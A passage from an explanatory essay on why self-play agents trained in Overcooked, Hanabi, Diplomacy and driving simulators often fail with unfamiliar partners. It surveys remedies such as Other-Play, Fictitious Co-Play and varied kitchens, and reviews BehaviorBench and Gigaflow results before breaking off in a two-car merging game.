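The agents from self-play and from the population scored very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the stand-in, where they struggled to match even a plain imitation of human play. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because the stand-in cooked more slowly than a trained agent. To find out how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the stand-in and used its score as a realistic upper limit for any partner. The self-play agents scored well below that limit, so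 they were also bad at working with a slow cook. The agent that had trained with the human imitation came closer to the limit.

Then 60 people each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with human data did better than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Averaged over the kitchens, its lead was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people made up some of the difference by learning the agent's habits, which the stand-in couldn't do. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for instance, the self-play agents usually expected traffic to go in only one direction, and they kept colliding with a human going the other way until the human gave up.

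Other researchers have replicated the main finding. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) reports that agents trained by self-play or together in a population overfit to their training partners and do worse with people. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents per kitchen by self-play and tested every pairing, without any human data. The agents did much worse with unfamiliar partners in three kitchens but almost no worse in the other two, where there are few good ways to do the job and separate runs tend to find the same ones.

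They doubt that conventions are the main cause, though. They illustrate this with a guessing game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button can light either of two bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which one lights. Bob has to name the animal. He can always tell which it is from whether the bulb is odd or even, so he and Alice don't need to agree on a convention. Yet Bobs trained by self-play failed with Alices from other training runs, because they had only learned about the bulbs that their own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random succeeded with all the Alices.

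To test this explanation in the kitchens, Gessler and colleagues let their ten agents play in every pairing, saved every tenth situation, and used the saved situations as starting points for further training. Each agent still trained only with itself. They repeated the procedure ten times during training, with these average scores:

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with itself | Ordinary training: with other runs | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with other runs |
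|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Practice in unfamiliar situations more than doubled the cross-play scores in two of the three difficult kitchens and nearly closed the gap in the third. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures came from situations the agents had never seen. The largest remaining gap, 71 points, is in the ring, where going clockwise or anticlockwise is a real convention.

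Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation and thought it unlikely, in part because a planning program, which calculates a near-optimal joint plan from any situation, also did badly with the stand-in. The two results are compatible because Gessler and colleagues paired skilled agents with each other, while the planner's partner was slower than predicted and often chose a different job.

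An unfamiliar situation can also cause trouble in a competitive game, as it did for KataGo. But even if it confuses both players of a zero-sum game, one still gains what the other loses, whereas two confused cooks both lose because they make no soup.

### Private codes in Hanabi

Conventions matter most when partners have to communicate. In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They can see each other's cards but not their own. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Since a hint can carry more than its literal meaning, good partners develop codes. A player who misreads a code may play a wrong card, which loses the team one of its three lives.

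Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with agents from other runs. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Neither agent was a poor player, and each agent's code worked well with the partners it had trained with.

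Their remedy, *Other-Play*, uses the symmetries of the game. The rules treat all colours alike, so swapping the names of the colours leaves the game unchanged. There are 5! = 120 ways to reorder five colours, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains before building this symmetry into the network itself. Ordinary self-play looks for the policy that maximises J(π, π). Other-Play maximises the average of

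J(π, φ(π))

over all the relabellings φ, where φ(π) is the same policy with its colours renamed. In practice, the program draws a random relabelling for each player at the start of a game. What one player sees as red may be blue to the other. A code such as "red means play your newest card" then fails most of the time and doesn't survive training, while a strategy that relies on the literal content of hints still works.

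Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They score only if they choose the same lever, getting 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play always settles on one of the nine 1-point levers, so players from two separate runs match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play treats those nine levers as interchangeable, so both players choose the tenth, the only one they can both single out, and score 0.9 every time. The method needs a distinguishing feature like this. It would not help the drivers in the passage, since left and right are mirror images, unless something set the cars apart, such as a rule that the car going uphill goes first.

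In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues combined Other-Play with an extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable:

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

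The scores in the first column are almost identical, so testing agents only with their own partners would not distinguish a method that works with outsiders from one that doesn't. Other-Play made a large difference, but the prediction task alone made a slightly larger one, presumably because it also ties the agent's play to facts about the cards. Other-Play does not rule out every code. An agent can still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", because renaming the colours doesn't change that code, and one of the agents learned to do this.

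Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent trained with both additions and one with an agent from earlier self-play work. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all three lives in 45% and 85% of games, respectively. Players kept their points after losing their last life, so both averages would be lower under the common rule that they then score zero. In 20 comparisons on the same deck, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15, lower in 3 and the same in 2.

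The self-play agent in this test was a poor partner for people, even though it had scored 20.99 with other runs that differed from it only in their random seed. A high cross-play score among such similar agents is therefore weak evidence of how well a policy will do with humans, though a low score is good evidence that it will fail with outsiders.

Later work supports the cross-play results more than the result with human partners. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) report in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that the best self-play policies commonly contain arbitrary codes that outsiders can't follow. Their method trains policies in levels, each a response to the one below, and gets competitive cross-play results without a list of symmetries. They made this kind of reasoning work by training all the levels at the same time, after an earlier attempt by Hu and colleagues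 had failed. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends Other-Play to learned changes of policy that keep the expected score about the same, including some that are not just relabellings.

Tests with people are harder to repeat, and the comparison above rests on one group of 20 people. As a substitute, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained stand-ins for human Hanabi players on a large collection of human games. They host the stand-ins on a controlled server so that different research groups can test with the same partners. They released only 3,079 of the games, to encourage methods that need little human data.

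### The same method with two players and with seven

Overcooked and Hanabi differ from Go in many ways besides being cooperative. The board game Diplomacy allows a closer comparison, because one training method has produced agents for both a purely competitive version and a version that requires cooperation. In the standard game, seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can attack, or it can support an attack by another unit, including another player's. In the "no-press" form, players can't talk to each other, so they have to work out each other's intentions from the moves.

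Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. On each turn, DORA takes a set of candidate moves for every player, including some newly discovered ones, and estimates an equilibrium among them. It then trains its networks on the result.

The researchers first used a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the same map and rules. This variant is zero-sum, so the minimax theorem applies. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as often as they liked beforehand. It averaged 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

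DORA was still far from an equilibrium. When Bakhtin and colleagues froze it and trained a second program to beat it, the second program won 90.5% of its games. Letting DORA search for extra moves during play reduced this only to 85.8%. If the two sides are worth 50% on average, DORA's exploitability is at least 0.36 in win probability even with the extra search. Strong human players with unlimited practice did not find enough of these weaknesses to win.

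The seven-player game is still zero-sum in total, but the minimax guarantee is no longer useful because it promises a player only what they could secure if the other six acted together against them. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) also notes that methods for this game can't rely on the simplifying properties of two-player zero-sum games. Any two players can gain at the expense of a third, and they usually have to. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin and Wu, 2022) describes cooperation as almost essential to victory, although only one player can win.

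Two players who want to attack a third together face the same problem as in the narrow passage. One has to attack and the other has to support exactly that attack. It doesn't matter which player takes which role, but the plan fails if both attack or both offer support.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA for this version too, and tested one copy of it in games with six copies of another program. One of these programs was DipNet, which Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained on more than 150,000 human games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). Another was SearchBot, a stronger program that adds search to a network trained on human games. A player's score is the square of its number of supply centres, divided by the sum of the same squares for all seven players. If everyone is equally good, each player averages one seventh, or 14.3%.

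| Lone player | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 3.2% and 7.5% (separate runs) |
| Self-play from a human start | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

Among DipNets, DORA scored more than an equal share, but less than half of what SearchBot scored against them. Among SearchBots, DORA scored less than an equal share. But a lone SearchBot scored only 1.1% among DORAs, so DORA is not just a weaker player. Each program did badly among players who followed the other's conventions.

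For the last entry in DORA's row, Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA a second time from a different random start, then had one copy from each run play with six copies from the other. The lone players scored 7.5% and 3.2%. In a two-player zero-sum game, two programs can't both lose to each other on average, but here both scored far below an equal share (about 14%) when outnumbered. A difference in strength therefore can't explain both results.

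The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the opponents were people in the two-player game and programs in the seven-player game, and the number of players changed along with the need for cooperation. The number of players alone does not seem to be the cause, since Bakhtin and colleagues note that self-play had already produced superhuman results in six-player poker, where players don't need allies. The evidence from separate runs is also weak because it comes from two runs by one research group, whereas researchers have shown the gap in Overcooked many times.

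The program in the last row of the table suggests a remedy. It began with networks trained on human games, and in self-play it chose only among moves proposed by the original human-like network, which the researchers never updated. It scored 36.3% among SearchBots, more than three times DORA's score, but only 3.2% among DORAs. That was slightly better than SearchBot's 1.1% but still far below an equal share, so its extra strength showed mainly among players with a human style. Bakhtin and Wu extended this approach with a learning method that keeps the policy close to human play, and some researchers now use human data in a similar way to keep driving policies close to human behavior.

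### More varied partners, or more varied kitchens

When human data is scarce, researchers can instead train an agent with many artificial partners. Strouse's method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, first trains several separate pairs by self-play and saves versions from the beginning, middle and end of their training. It then trains a new agent to work well with all of the saved versions. Because the pairs train separately, they develop different conventions, and the early versions are slow or clumsy partners. When paired with people in Overcooked, the new agents scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play or with an imitation of human play, and people preferred them as partners.

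The method covers only the kinds of partner that self-play produces. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup takes less work than tomato soup, so partners trained for points all learn to make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may want to make tomato soup, and in one recorded case the trained agent spoiled the human's soup. The problem here is a difference in preferences rather than conventions, since the human wants something that no training partner ever wanted.

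People also follow different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) looked at the situations in the ring-shaped kitchen where the right move depends on the convention. The convention found by ordinary self-play suited only half of them, so an agent that had learned a single human-like convention would still often have been wrong.

Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens instead of the partners. Their program can generate about 10^17 different solvable kitchens, and they trained an agent by plain self-play in a constantly changing selection of them. Carroll and colleagues had proposed a similar experiment in 2019, reasoning that an agent that has to cope with any kitchen might need more general habits. For example, a habit of walking to the third square from the left and picking something up is useless if what is on that square keeps changing.

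These agents had not trained in the five standard kitchens, yet they cooperated better there with agents from other training runs than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in those kitchens did. In 100 further kitchens that were new to all the agents, the agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero.

Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the hardest standard kitchens. The agents trained in many kitchens scored higher with people than the Fictitious Co-Play agents did, but lower than the E3T agents. The E3T agents had trained in the test kitchen with a partner whose actions were partly random. Participants still rated the agents trained in many kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating, and these agents bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues suspect that these agents had learned a general habit of getting out of the way, which sometimes lowers their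 score.

These results fit the finding by Gessler and colleagues that many failures come from unfamiliar situations, since a changing kitchen exposes agents to many of them. They do not show that varied surroundings can get agents to agree on a pure convention. A driver could learn to keep right in a billion different passages and still block everyone who keeps left. A cook can usually see which way the other is going and respond, whereas the drivers in this example have to choose at the same moment.

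*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) goes further by varying both partners and kitchens. Its agents did better than those from earlier methods, including training that varied only the kitchens, when paired with agents from other training runs and with stand-ins for humans. It also tested them with 73 people. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that a more varied set of partners is often not enough. They block off some of the game's states during training to create virtual variants of one environment, in which the agent meets many kinds of imperfect partner. They too report good results with people. The weakness of self-play agents with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked is well documented, and several methods reduce it, but there is less evidence so far for the newest methods.

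### Language models trained on both kinds of game

Language models increasingly work in groups, so the difference between opponents and partners matters for them too. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, producing one specialist for each game and one generalist trained on all three. They compared each player's results with the average for its own role, as in the earlier SPIRAL system, which used only competitive games. This comparison mattered less in Hanabi, where both players receive the same reward.

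They then placed the models in two existing systems that use several language-model agents to answer mathematics and science questions. In one the agents debate, and in the other they cooperate. These are the average scores over seven tests:

| Games used in training | Debating system | Cooperative system |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Noughts and crosses | 75.0 | 80.2 |
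| Kuhn poker | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Small Hanabi | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three | 76.0 | 82.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games teach skills for debate and cooperative games teach skills for collaboration. The evidence for this is weak. The two competitive specialists were about one point ahead of the Hanabi specialist in debate, but the poker specialist did as well as the Hanabi specialist in the cooperative system. The evidence that training on all three games helps is stronger, since the generalist had the highest average in both systems. Its largest gain, 10 points on the AIME mathematics competition, amounts to three more correct answers out of 30.

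Varied opponents mattered even in these small games. A model trained against a fixed noughts and crosses expert did better than the self-play model at noughts and crosses, but worse at the related game Connect Four. A model trained against a fixed poker expert scored zero at all the other games.

*MARSHAL* scores the cooperative games only by having the model play with itself, so it does not test whether a language model can play Hanabi with a stranger. Hu and colleagues found, with much smaller networks, that self-play scores can be nearly perfect even when cross-play scores are very low.

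*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses games designed for this question. One is based on Tiny Hanabi, a miniature game whose original payoff table has a single best joint policy, worth 10 points, so two models that both find it will match. The altered version has two equally good conventions and a safe option worth fewer points. Like the lever worth 0.9, the safe option lets two unfamiliar partners coordinate without guessing each other's convention, but a model trained only with its own copies would have no reason to choose it.

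## How well do self-play drivers cope with traffic they did not train with?

Agents trained by self-play to cook or play Hanabi often fail with unfamiliar partners, and a self-play driver could fail the same way if it relies on other cars behaving like its copies. Test results are mixed. Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play driver caused collisions about eight times as often among rule-based cars as among its own copies. But Gigaflow's driver beat the best earlier programs on three outside benchmarks without further training.

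### The same scenes with eight kinds of traffic

BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig and colleagues released in May 2026, repeatedly tests a trained driver in the same scenes, changing only the traffic. In the notation used earlier, it measures J(π, σ) for a fixed π as σ changes. This is close to the frozen-driver test proposed earlier, except that the traffic varies in type rather than training time.

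Each scene starts from a recording in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real drives in six American cities. One car has about nine seconds to get within two metres of its goal. A formula ranks the scenes by how much the cars have to interact. It includes, for example, the number of recorded paths that cross the car's own path and the time the car spent within three seconds of hitting something. It halves the result if the trip needs no turn or lane change. The 1,000 highest-ranked scenes form the interactive set, and another 1,000 form a random set.

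A trip scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise the score is

0.2 · comfort + 0.5 · lane alignment + 0.3 · lane centring,

where each term lies between 0 and 1. The published scores multiply this by 100. A geometric rule decides who caused a collision. A car that drives into a stationary car, or into one ahead of it, is at fault, and a car that is standing still never is. Contact from the side counts only if the tested car was changing lanes.

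Five planners (programs that drive the tested car) took the test:

- **IDM** follows its lane and adjusts its speed to the car in front.
- **PDM**, a rule-based planner that won a 2023 competition on nuPlan, generates 15 IDM-style plans with different target speeds. It checks them against a forecast in which every other car keeps its present velocity for four seconds, then carries out the best one. It can't change lanes.
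- **SMART** is a network that learned to imitate recorded human driving.
- **The self-play planner** is a network with 614,000 parameters that trained for 10^11 steps. Its reward covered only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, with the same weights for every car.
- **The hybrid** uses PDM unless all 15 plans score zero. It then takes the self-play network's eight most probable actions, simulates each for one second and picks the best.

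IDM, SMART and the self-play planner also serve as traffic, and so does log replay, in which the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. The remaining kinds come from a second self-play network, which the researchers trained with reward conditioning. It can drive aggressively, normally or cautiously, or supply a mixture of all three. These are the scores on the interactive scenes:

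| Traffic | IDM | PDM | SMART | Self-play | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play planner | 20.5 | 29.1 | 33.3 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| IDM | 15.1 | 24.0 | 27.7 | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| SMART | 15.7 | 30.4 | 36.2 | 48.5 | 54.1 |
| Log replay | 12.1 | 20.6 | 37.7 | 38.8 | 41.7 |
| Aggressive | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.9 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| Normal | 19.2 | 29.6 | 33.2 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
| Cautious | 12.4 | 16.5 | 21.5 | 44.3 | 47.6 |
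| Mixed styles | 16.4 | 24.6 | 29.5 | 51.5 | 56.7 |

### How much of the drop is due to unfamiliar traffic?

The self-play planner scored 59.5 among copies of itself, 46.7 among IDM cars and 38.8 among cars replayed from logs. It reached its goal in 96.9% of scenes with its copies, 80.2% with IDM cars and 63.7% in log replay. Its score among copies looks low given how often it reached its goal there, but it lost most of the remaining points for harsh acceleration and poor lane-keeping, which its reward did not take into account.

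All five planners score higher among self-play cars than among IDM cars. Even the IDM planner scores higher among self-play cars (20.5) than among other IDM cars (15.1). The self-play planner scores 27% higher in self-play traffic, while IDM, PDM and SMART score between 20% and 36% higher. Self-play traffic therefore seems to be easier for every planner, presumably because its cars respond to a vehicle coming from the side, whereas an IDM car responds mainly to the one ahead. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play drivers overfit to the cars they train with, but unfamiliar traffic probably doesn't explain the whole drop in the self-play planner's score among IDM cars.

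Collision rates are better evidence of overfitting. This table gives the percentage of interactive scenes in which the planner caused a collision:

| Traffic | PDM | SMART | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play planner | 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| SMART | 1.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| IDM | 1.7 | 14.3 | 4.0 |
| Log replay | 3.1 | 8.7 | 21.2 |
| Aggressive | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Cautious | 1.0 | 15.3 | 5.9 |

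Replacing self-play traffic with SMART traffic (the top two rows) hardly changes the rates for PDM and SMART, so SMART cars are not much more dangerous in general. For the self-play planner, the same change raises collisions from 5 to 46 per 1,000 scenes. That difference is too large to be chance, and the most likely cause is that the planner learned to depend on how its copies drive. SMART cars are also the most human-like of the traffic that reacts, scoring 0.74 for realism, compared with 0.64 for self-play cars and 0.80 for the recordings themselves.

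The evidence from IDM traffic is weaker. The self-play planner's rate is eight times as high in IDM traffic as among copies of itself, but SMART's rate also quadruples, and SMART had trained with neither kind of traffic.

Log replay is harsh in a different way, because the recorded cars can't react to the tested car. If the tested car reaches a junction a second earlier than the recorded human did, a car that didn't brake in the recording still won't brake. A real driver would usually try to stop, so the 21.2% overstates the danger on a real road. Log replay also favours imitators, since a planner that copied the recorded human exactly would stay clear of everyone. SMART gets its best score in log replay.

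Despite overfitting, the self-play planner outscored IDM, PDM and SMART on the interactive scenes in all eight kinds of traffic, although its lead over SMART in log replay was only about one point. On the random scenes, PDM outscored it in every kind of traffic because PDM drives more smoothly. Among IDM cars, for example, PDM scored 63.7 and the self-play planner 58.8, even though PDM reached its goal in only 67.7% of the scenes and the self-play planner in 92.2%.

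The hybrid's results suggest that a simple check can prevent many of the collisions. The hybrid's collision rate among IDM cars is 0.5%, an eighth of the self-play planner's and lower than its own 0.9% among self-play cars, but it reaches fewer goals, 66.7% instead of 80.2%. The check helps less in log replay, where the hybrid still causes a collision in 14.6% of scenes.

### More self-play did not close the gap

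Distelzweig and colleagues also tested earlier training checkpoints of the self-play planner. Among self-play cars, every checkpoint had an at-fault collision rate close to zero. Among IDM cars, the rate was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve up to 10^11 training steps. The gap between the two kinds of traffic was even larger for a second planner, whose reward also covered comfort and lane-keeping. That reward penalized collisions six times as heavily, so a weak penalty does not seem to explain the gap.

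The flat curve makes sense because the planner had few collisions to learn from in training. A driver that causes a collision in 0.5% of scenes among its copies has a learnability, counting only these collisions, of 0.005 × 0.995, or about 0.005. Among IDM cars, where it causes a collision in 4% of scenes, the figure would be 0.038. The mistakes it makes with IDM cars rarely lead to a crash in training, so another ten billion steps of the same training do little to correct them.

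However, the curves end well short of Gigaflow's scale. Each step in this simulator lasts 0.1 seconds, so 10^11 steps amount to about 317 years of driving. Gigaflow used a trillion steps, each of them longer, for a total of 9,500 years, about 30 times as much.

### Cautious traffic is harder than aggressive traffic

Every planner scores lower among cautious cars than among aggressive ones. On the interactive scenes, PDM falls from 34.0 to 16.5 and the self-play planner from 58.4 to 44.3. The drops are smaller on the random scenes, where PDM falls from 66.0 to 57.7 and the self-play planner from 63.0 to 56.8.

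This complicates the simple contrast between games and traffic. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, cautious cars that keep yielding block the tested car's way. The share of goals reached falls most in proportion for PDM, from 35.2% to 17.2%, because it can't change lanes. The self-play planner can go round an obstacle, but its share still drops from 96.2% to 76.0%.

Familiarity could explain part of the self-play planner's result. The planner trained with a low collision weight (0.5) and no penalty for discomfort. The aggressive cars have a collision weight of 0.2 and no discomfort penalty, so they probably drive much like the copies it trained with, while the cautious cars have a collision weight of 3. But familiarity can't explain why IDM and PDM have the same trouble, since both follow fixed rules and never trained with other cars.

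More surprisingly, the planners also cause more collisions among cautious cars. The self-play planner's rate rises from 0.9% to 5.9%, and SMART's from 1.7% to 15.3%. The rule for assigning fault may account for some of the increase, because driving into a stationary car always counts against the planner and cautious cars presumably stop more often. The cars' hesitation may also contribute. When the researchers used the reward-conditioned network to drive the tested car among IDM traffic, its cautious version collided slightly more often than its normal version. They suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can provoke collisions that a more decisive driver would avoid.

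BehaviorBench's cautious and normal cars have the same collision weight, but the reward penalizes cautious cars more for harsh acceleration and for straying from their lane. Cautious cars also earn the reward for reaching their goal only if they arrive at less than 5 metres per second (18 km/h), while the limit is 20 metres per second for normal cars and 30 for aggressive ones. None of these rewards includes the time that other cars lose. A cautious car therefore protects itself and its passengers' comfort, and the car behind it bears much of the delay. BehaviorBench has no traffic that also tries not to hold others up. Whether more careful traffic makes a trip easier therefore also depends on how much the reward or the test penalizes delay.

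The simulator probably exaggerates the difference between cautious and aggressive traffic. It removes cars that reach their goals, crash or leave the road, so an aggressive car that reaches its goal quickly or crashes on the way soon stops being an obstacle, while a cautious car stays where it is. On a real street, a wreck would block the lane. The scenes also have no working traffic lights or stop signs to settle who goes first, and a delay of a few seconds can push a car past the nine-second limit. The effect plausibly runs in the same direction on real roads, but this benchmark is a poor guide to its size there.

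### Gigaflow on other people's benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their trained policy on three outside benchmarks. They did not train it on any of the recorded drives or design it around any one benchmark's scoring.

| Benchmark | Traffic around the tested car | Gigaflow | Best earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | Rule-based cars that can change lanes, and scripted events | 94.7 | 88.3 |
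| nuPlan | IDM cars that follow the centre of the lane | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | IDM cars that follow recorded human paths | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The CARLA routes are one to three kilometres long and include surprises such as a pedestrian who runs into the road. The other two benchmarks use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds that start from real recordings. Waymax has no overall score, so the researchers calculated one. They took the distance covered as a percentage of the recorded human's distance, capped at 100%, and multiplied it by the share of scenes without a collision or an exit from the road. They assumed that the earlier programs covered the full distance, which favours those programs.

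The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, a rate of 0.42%. The researchers examined every one:

- About 104 (55.6%) were unavoidable, in their judgement, because a simulated car behaved badly, for instance by swerving straight into the tested car.
- About 78 (41.7%) were scenes that began with the car already overlapping something, usually a pedestrian.
- Five (2.7%) were avoidable and the policy's fault.

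On this count, the policy caused an avoidable collision about once in 8,800 scenes. The researchers were judging their own system, so some scepticism is warranted, but they published videos of all the incidents. Having the tested car repeat what the recorded human did also supports their count. It then has a collision in 0.61% of scenes, more often than with Gigaflow's policy, so many of the collisions must come from errors in the recordings or from the simulated traffic.

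On nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and the researchers blame none of them on its driving. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians who walked into the car, and two from other vehicles that ran red lights. The benchmark's automatic check did count some as the policy's fault, and gave it 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. BehaviorBench's rule for assigning fault follows nuPlan's, so its at-fault collision rates may also include some collisions that a human reviewer would excuse.

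These results are strong evidence that a self-play policy can handle cars it did not train with. But all the other cars in these tests follow hand-written rules, even where their paths come from human recordings. None of the tests includes drivers from another training run, networks that imitate people, or human drivers.

### Why did Gigaflow do so much better?

Part of the answer could be that Gigaflow was tested on easier benchmarks. PDM, which involves no learning, scores 92.1 on nuPlan, less than two points below Gigaflow. On BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, which also use IDM traffic, it scores 24.0. A high score on nuPlan therefore doesn't show that a driver can negotiate with other cars.

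Easy tests can't be the whole explanation, because a version of BehaviorBench's self-play planner trained on nuPlan's maps scored only 67.2 on the nuPlan test. Much of the gap came from driving style, since the planner scored 39.2 for comfort, compared with 96.4 for Gigaflow. But it also scored only 91.5 for avoiding collisions. The Waymax results support the same conclusion. BehaviorBench's random scenes come from the same pool of recordings as the Waymax scenes. Among IDM cars, the self-play planner caused a collision in 1.4% of these random scenes, more than three times Gigaflow's rate of 0.42% for collisions of every kind. The comparison is rough because the two simulators use different versions of IDM.

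The self-play planner collided far more often in log replay than in any other traffic because replayed cars can't react. None of Gigaflow's three benchmarks has traffic like this, since their cars can at least brake. The planner's collisions with IDM and SMART cars need another explanation, because those cars do react.

Distelzweig and colleagues credit reward conditioning combined with very large scale. Gigaflow's drivers meet cautious, hurried and reckless cars in training and can't see which is which, so they can't safely assume another car will give way. The erratic drivers the researchers added and the random noise in how vehicles move should have a similar effect.

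The starting policy in *CounterPlay* is the closest thing to a test of varied weights. It trained with reward conditioning for the same 10^11 steps as the self-play planner and scored higher in all eight kinds of traffic on the interactive scenes, by 16.9 points in log replay and 10.5 among SMART cars, but by only 2.3 among IDM cars. However, its reward also covered comfort and lane-keeping, which the score counts. On average, it caused fewer collisions (3.8% of scenes versus 5.5%) but completed fewer trips (68% versus 84%), so its higher scores may only reflect more careful driving and better comfort and lane-keeping.

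It is also unclear how much scale matters. A policy in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* trained with varied weights on 57 years of driving. On CARLA, it hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy, although it did far worse overall. Variety may therefore partly make up for less scale, but the evidence is weak because the policy also completed much less of its routes than Gigaflow's did.

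Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did smaller training runs without reward conditioning or without randomized rewards, and compared their combined errors on nuPlan, Waymax and CARLA. This tests whether those features improve the policy's scores, but a better driver would make fewer errors in any traffic. Testing whether varied weights make a driver less dependent on copies of itself also requires measuring how each version drives among its copies. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* comes closer, since it tested its drivers in self-play, in log replay and with drivers from other training runs. It reports that the gains from its training method held up in all three, but it studies adaptation to a new city, not the effect of varied weights.

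### A comparison that would separate the explanations

The easiest test would be to run the trained Gigaflow policy on BehaviorBench's interactive scenes. If it rarely caused collisions among SMART-controlled and cautious cars, easier benchmarks could not explain its earlier success. If its collision rate rose as sharply as the self-play planner's did, the earlier results would look much less general.

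That would still leave varied weights and scale tangled together, because Gigaflow has both. To separate them, a researcher could train four drivers with the same network, the same reward terms and the same maps:

| | 10^11 steps | 10^12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward weights | Driver A | Driver B |
| Varied reward weights | Driver C | Driver D |

Each driver would then face its own copies, drivers from other runs of the same method, and the outside traffic in BehaviorBench. The main measure would be the rise in each driver's collision rate when it drives among others instead of its copies. If the rise is much smaller for C than for A, variety helps even without more training. If it is much smaller for B than for A, scale helps even without variety. Both could be true, or the benefit could appear only in D if a driver needs a lot of practice to cope with so many styles. All four should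 use the same weights in the test, so that a careful style isn't mistaken for an ability to cope with strangers. Rule-based planners such as PDM should drive in the same traffic to show how much harder the unfamiliar traffic is for every driver.

Measuring the effect of traffic that can't react would require a separate, simple test. The other cars would follow their recorded paths in two runs, once at their recorded speeds and once with IDM controlling their speeds, as in Waymax. Since the paths would be the same, any difference in the collision rate would come from the other cars' ability to slow down or stop.

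## What happens when the vehicles' interests conflict?

Two drivers who reach a merge at the same moment both want to avoid a crash, but each would rather go first. If one becomes a better driver, the other may be just as safe but lose time.

### A merging game

In this constructed example, two cars choose at the same time whether to go or yield. The first number in each cell is car A's payoff and the second is car B's.

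| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |

If both cars go, they crash, and if both yield, they waste a little time before one of them moves. Splitting the payoffs into a shared part and a contested part, as before, shows that the cars' interests conflict only over which one goes first. The shared part is −10 for a crash and −1 for a standoff, and the contested part is zero in both cases. If one car goes and the other yields, the shared part is 1, and the contested part is 1 in favour of the car that went first.

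In two of the game's equilibria, one car always goes and the other always yields. The cars have to take different roles, like two Diplomacy players planning an attack together, but here both want to be the one that goes.

Cars that run the same policy and can't tell their roles apart have to randomise. If B goes with probability g, A's expected payoffs are

going: −10g + 2(1 − g) = 2 − 12g

yielding: 0 · g − 1 · (1 − g) = g − 1.

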